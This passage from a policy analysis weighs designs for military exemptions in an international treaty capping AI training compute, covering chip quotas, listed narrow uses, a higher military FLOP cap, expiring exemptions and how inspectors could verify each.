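| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 6 weeks | 89 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2 weeks | 30 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 4 to 5 days | 10 |

After about three and a half years, the quota would have to fall to 16 chips. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of that size unmonitored everywhere, so any small firm could then do in a year what the exempt site could do at the start, and the exemption would hardly matter.

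Progress sometimes comes in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. An exempt laboratory that made a similar discovery could do with 800 chips what now takes 5,760, and nobody outside it would know.

Limits on research could slow this down. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including methods for finding covert projects and for monitoring organisations that declare risky work. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would also read the code of medium-sized runs to check that they used only approved techniques. But the quota exists so that nobody reads the code at exempt sites, which could therefore become the best places to develop forbidden methods.

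An automatic reduction in the quota would help more. The treaty could cut it by two-thirds every year unless the parties agreed that progress had been slower. Each year, an army would have to open some of its exempt chips to inspection or switch them off. Generals might accept a quota of 800 chips at signing but resist the cut to 267 a year later.

### Listed uses and a higher military cap

An exemption for listed narrow uses would allow tasks such as recognising missiles on radar or submarines on sonar, and forbid anything else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that states could define limits on military models through their training data. Most narrow systems would fit under the cap, so an army that asked to train one with 10^26 FLOP would raise suspicion.

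Somebody would also have to check the data. Confidential Computing could help, because it lets a chip run an agreed test on encrypted data and report only whether the data passed. The UK AI Security Institute has used versions of it to test Anthropic's models without exposing the models. Ansari finds that current versions can't cover a job spread across many AI chips, as any large run is. A state might also submit harmless radar images for the test and train on something else. A separate FLOP ceiling for each listed use would make the clause safer, because a state would gain little from a false declaration.

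A higher cap for declared military training runs avoids arguments about individual tasks. The treaty might set 10^24 FLOP for civilians and 10^25 FLOP for armed forces. If training efficiency triples each year, the tenfold allowance gives armed forces a lead of about two years, so civilian developers could match today's military models in 2028 or 2029. Some governments might tolerate a gap of that size.

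The two caps would recreate the problem that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided by setting one limit for military and peaceful nuclear explosions. A company would have a reason to call its training run military, and inspectors would have to decide whether it was. They would also need to measure total computation, which is the least mature of the checks. Counting chips could replace that measurement. If the armed forces kept all their training at sites with no more than 800 H100-equivalents in total, they couldn't exceed 10^25 FLOP in a year, whatever they ran.

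### An exemption that expires

Any of these exemptions could be temporary. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a similar time limit on emergency changes to thresholds. The head of its technical body can make such a change immediately, but it lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A military exemption could likewise end on a fixed date, perhaps two years after the treaty took effect, unless every council member voted to renew it.

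Each government can end its rival's exemption by voting against renewal, but it would lose its own as well. Drafters would also have to specify what happens when the exemption lapses. The chips could return to ordinary inspection, but any model the army had trained would still exist. The treaty could forbid training the model further or releasing it to companies, but the people who built it would still know how.

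The best reason for a time limit is that monitoring equipment should improve. A government could keep inspectors out of its most sensitive sites until secure meters were ready, then accept the meters instead. But if the meters took five years, threefold annual progress would make the same exempt chips 243 times as productive by then, compared with nine times after two years. A short exemption with strict conditions for renewal is therefore much safer than a promise to inspect once the technology is mature.

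Chips could enforce the date if they needed a regularly renewed electronic licence. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when the licence expires. The hardware still needs development. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets others disable their chips, and armed forces would surely be among the first to object.

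### Comparing the designs

The table is based on a cap of 10^25 FLOP or less. The column on Washington and Beijing covers the politics of approval there, and the last column shows whether the rule is equal in practice as well as in wording.

| Design | Does it limit training? | Can inspectors check the line? | Could Washington and Beijing approve it? | Does it treat states alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
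| Cap with managed access | Yes, if the checks work | Partly now, better with secure meters | Hard for both, though each has accepted managed access before | Yes, if all may use the same access rules |
| Rival's approval for each run | Only when one side refuses | Yes, for declared runs | Possible, since each gains a veto | No, two states decide |
| Different chip quotas | Yes for a few years, if the quotas are small | Yes for declared chips, no for hidden ones | Possible, after a fight over numbers | No |
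| Same quota for every party | Yes for a few years, if the quota is small | Yes for declared chips, no for hidden ones | Easier for Beijing than for Washington | Mostly |
| Listed narrow uses | Yes, if states are honest | Not without seeing the data | Easy to sign, but of little use to either | In wording |
| Higher cap for military runs | Partly | Only through chip counts for now | Attractive to both armed forces | In wording, but it favours large militaries |
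| Exemption that expires | Little until it lapses | The date, yes | Easier than a permanent limit | Depends on the exemption |

Several of these designs work better together. Each party could have the same small quota of military chips that inspectors may only count, with managed access for all its other military chips. The quota would shrink each year and lapse after two years unless the parties renewed it. Inspectors could check the quota with existing methods, and other governments would have the same right to a quota as the United States and China.

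The combination would still depend on finding undeclared chips, and it would place heavy demands on the largest military computing centres. El Capitan alone has about 55 times as many chips as the quota allows. The Energy Department would have to admit inspectors to it under managed access, move its AI work to a much smaller machine, or persuade China to accept a larger quota and then grant China the same.
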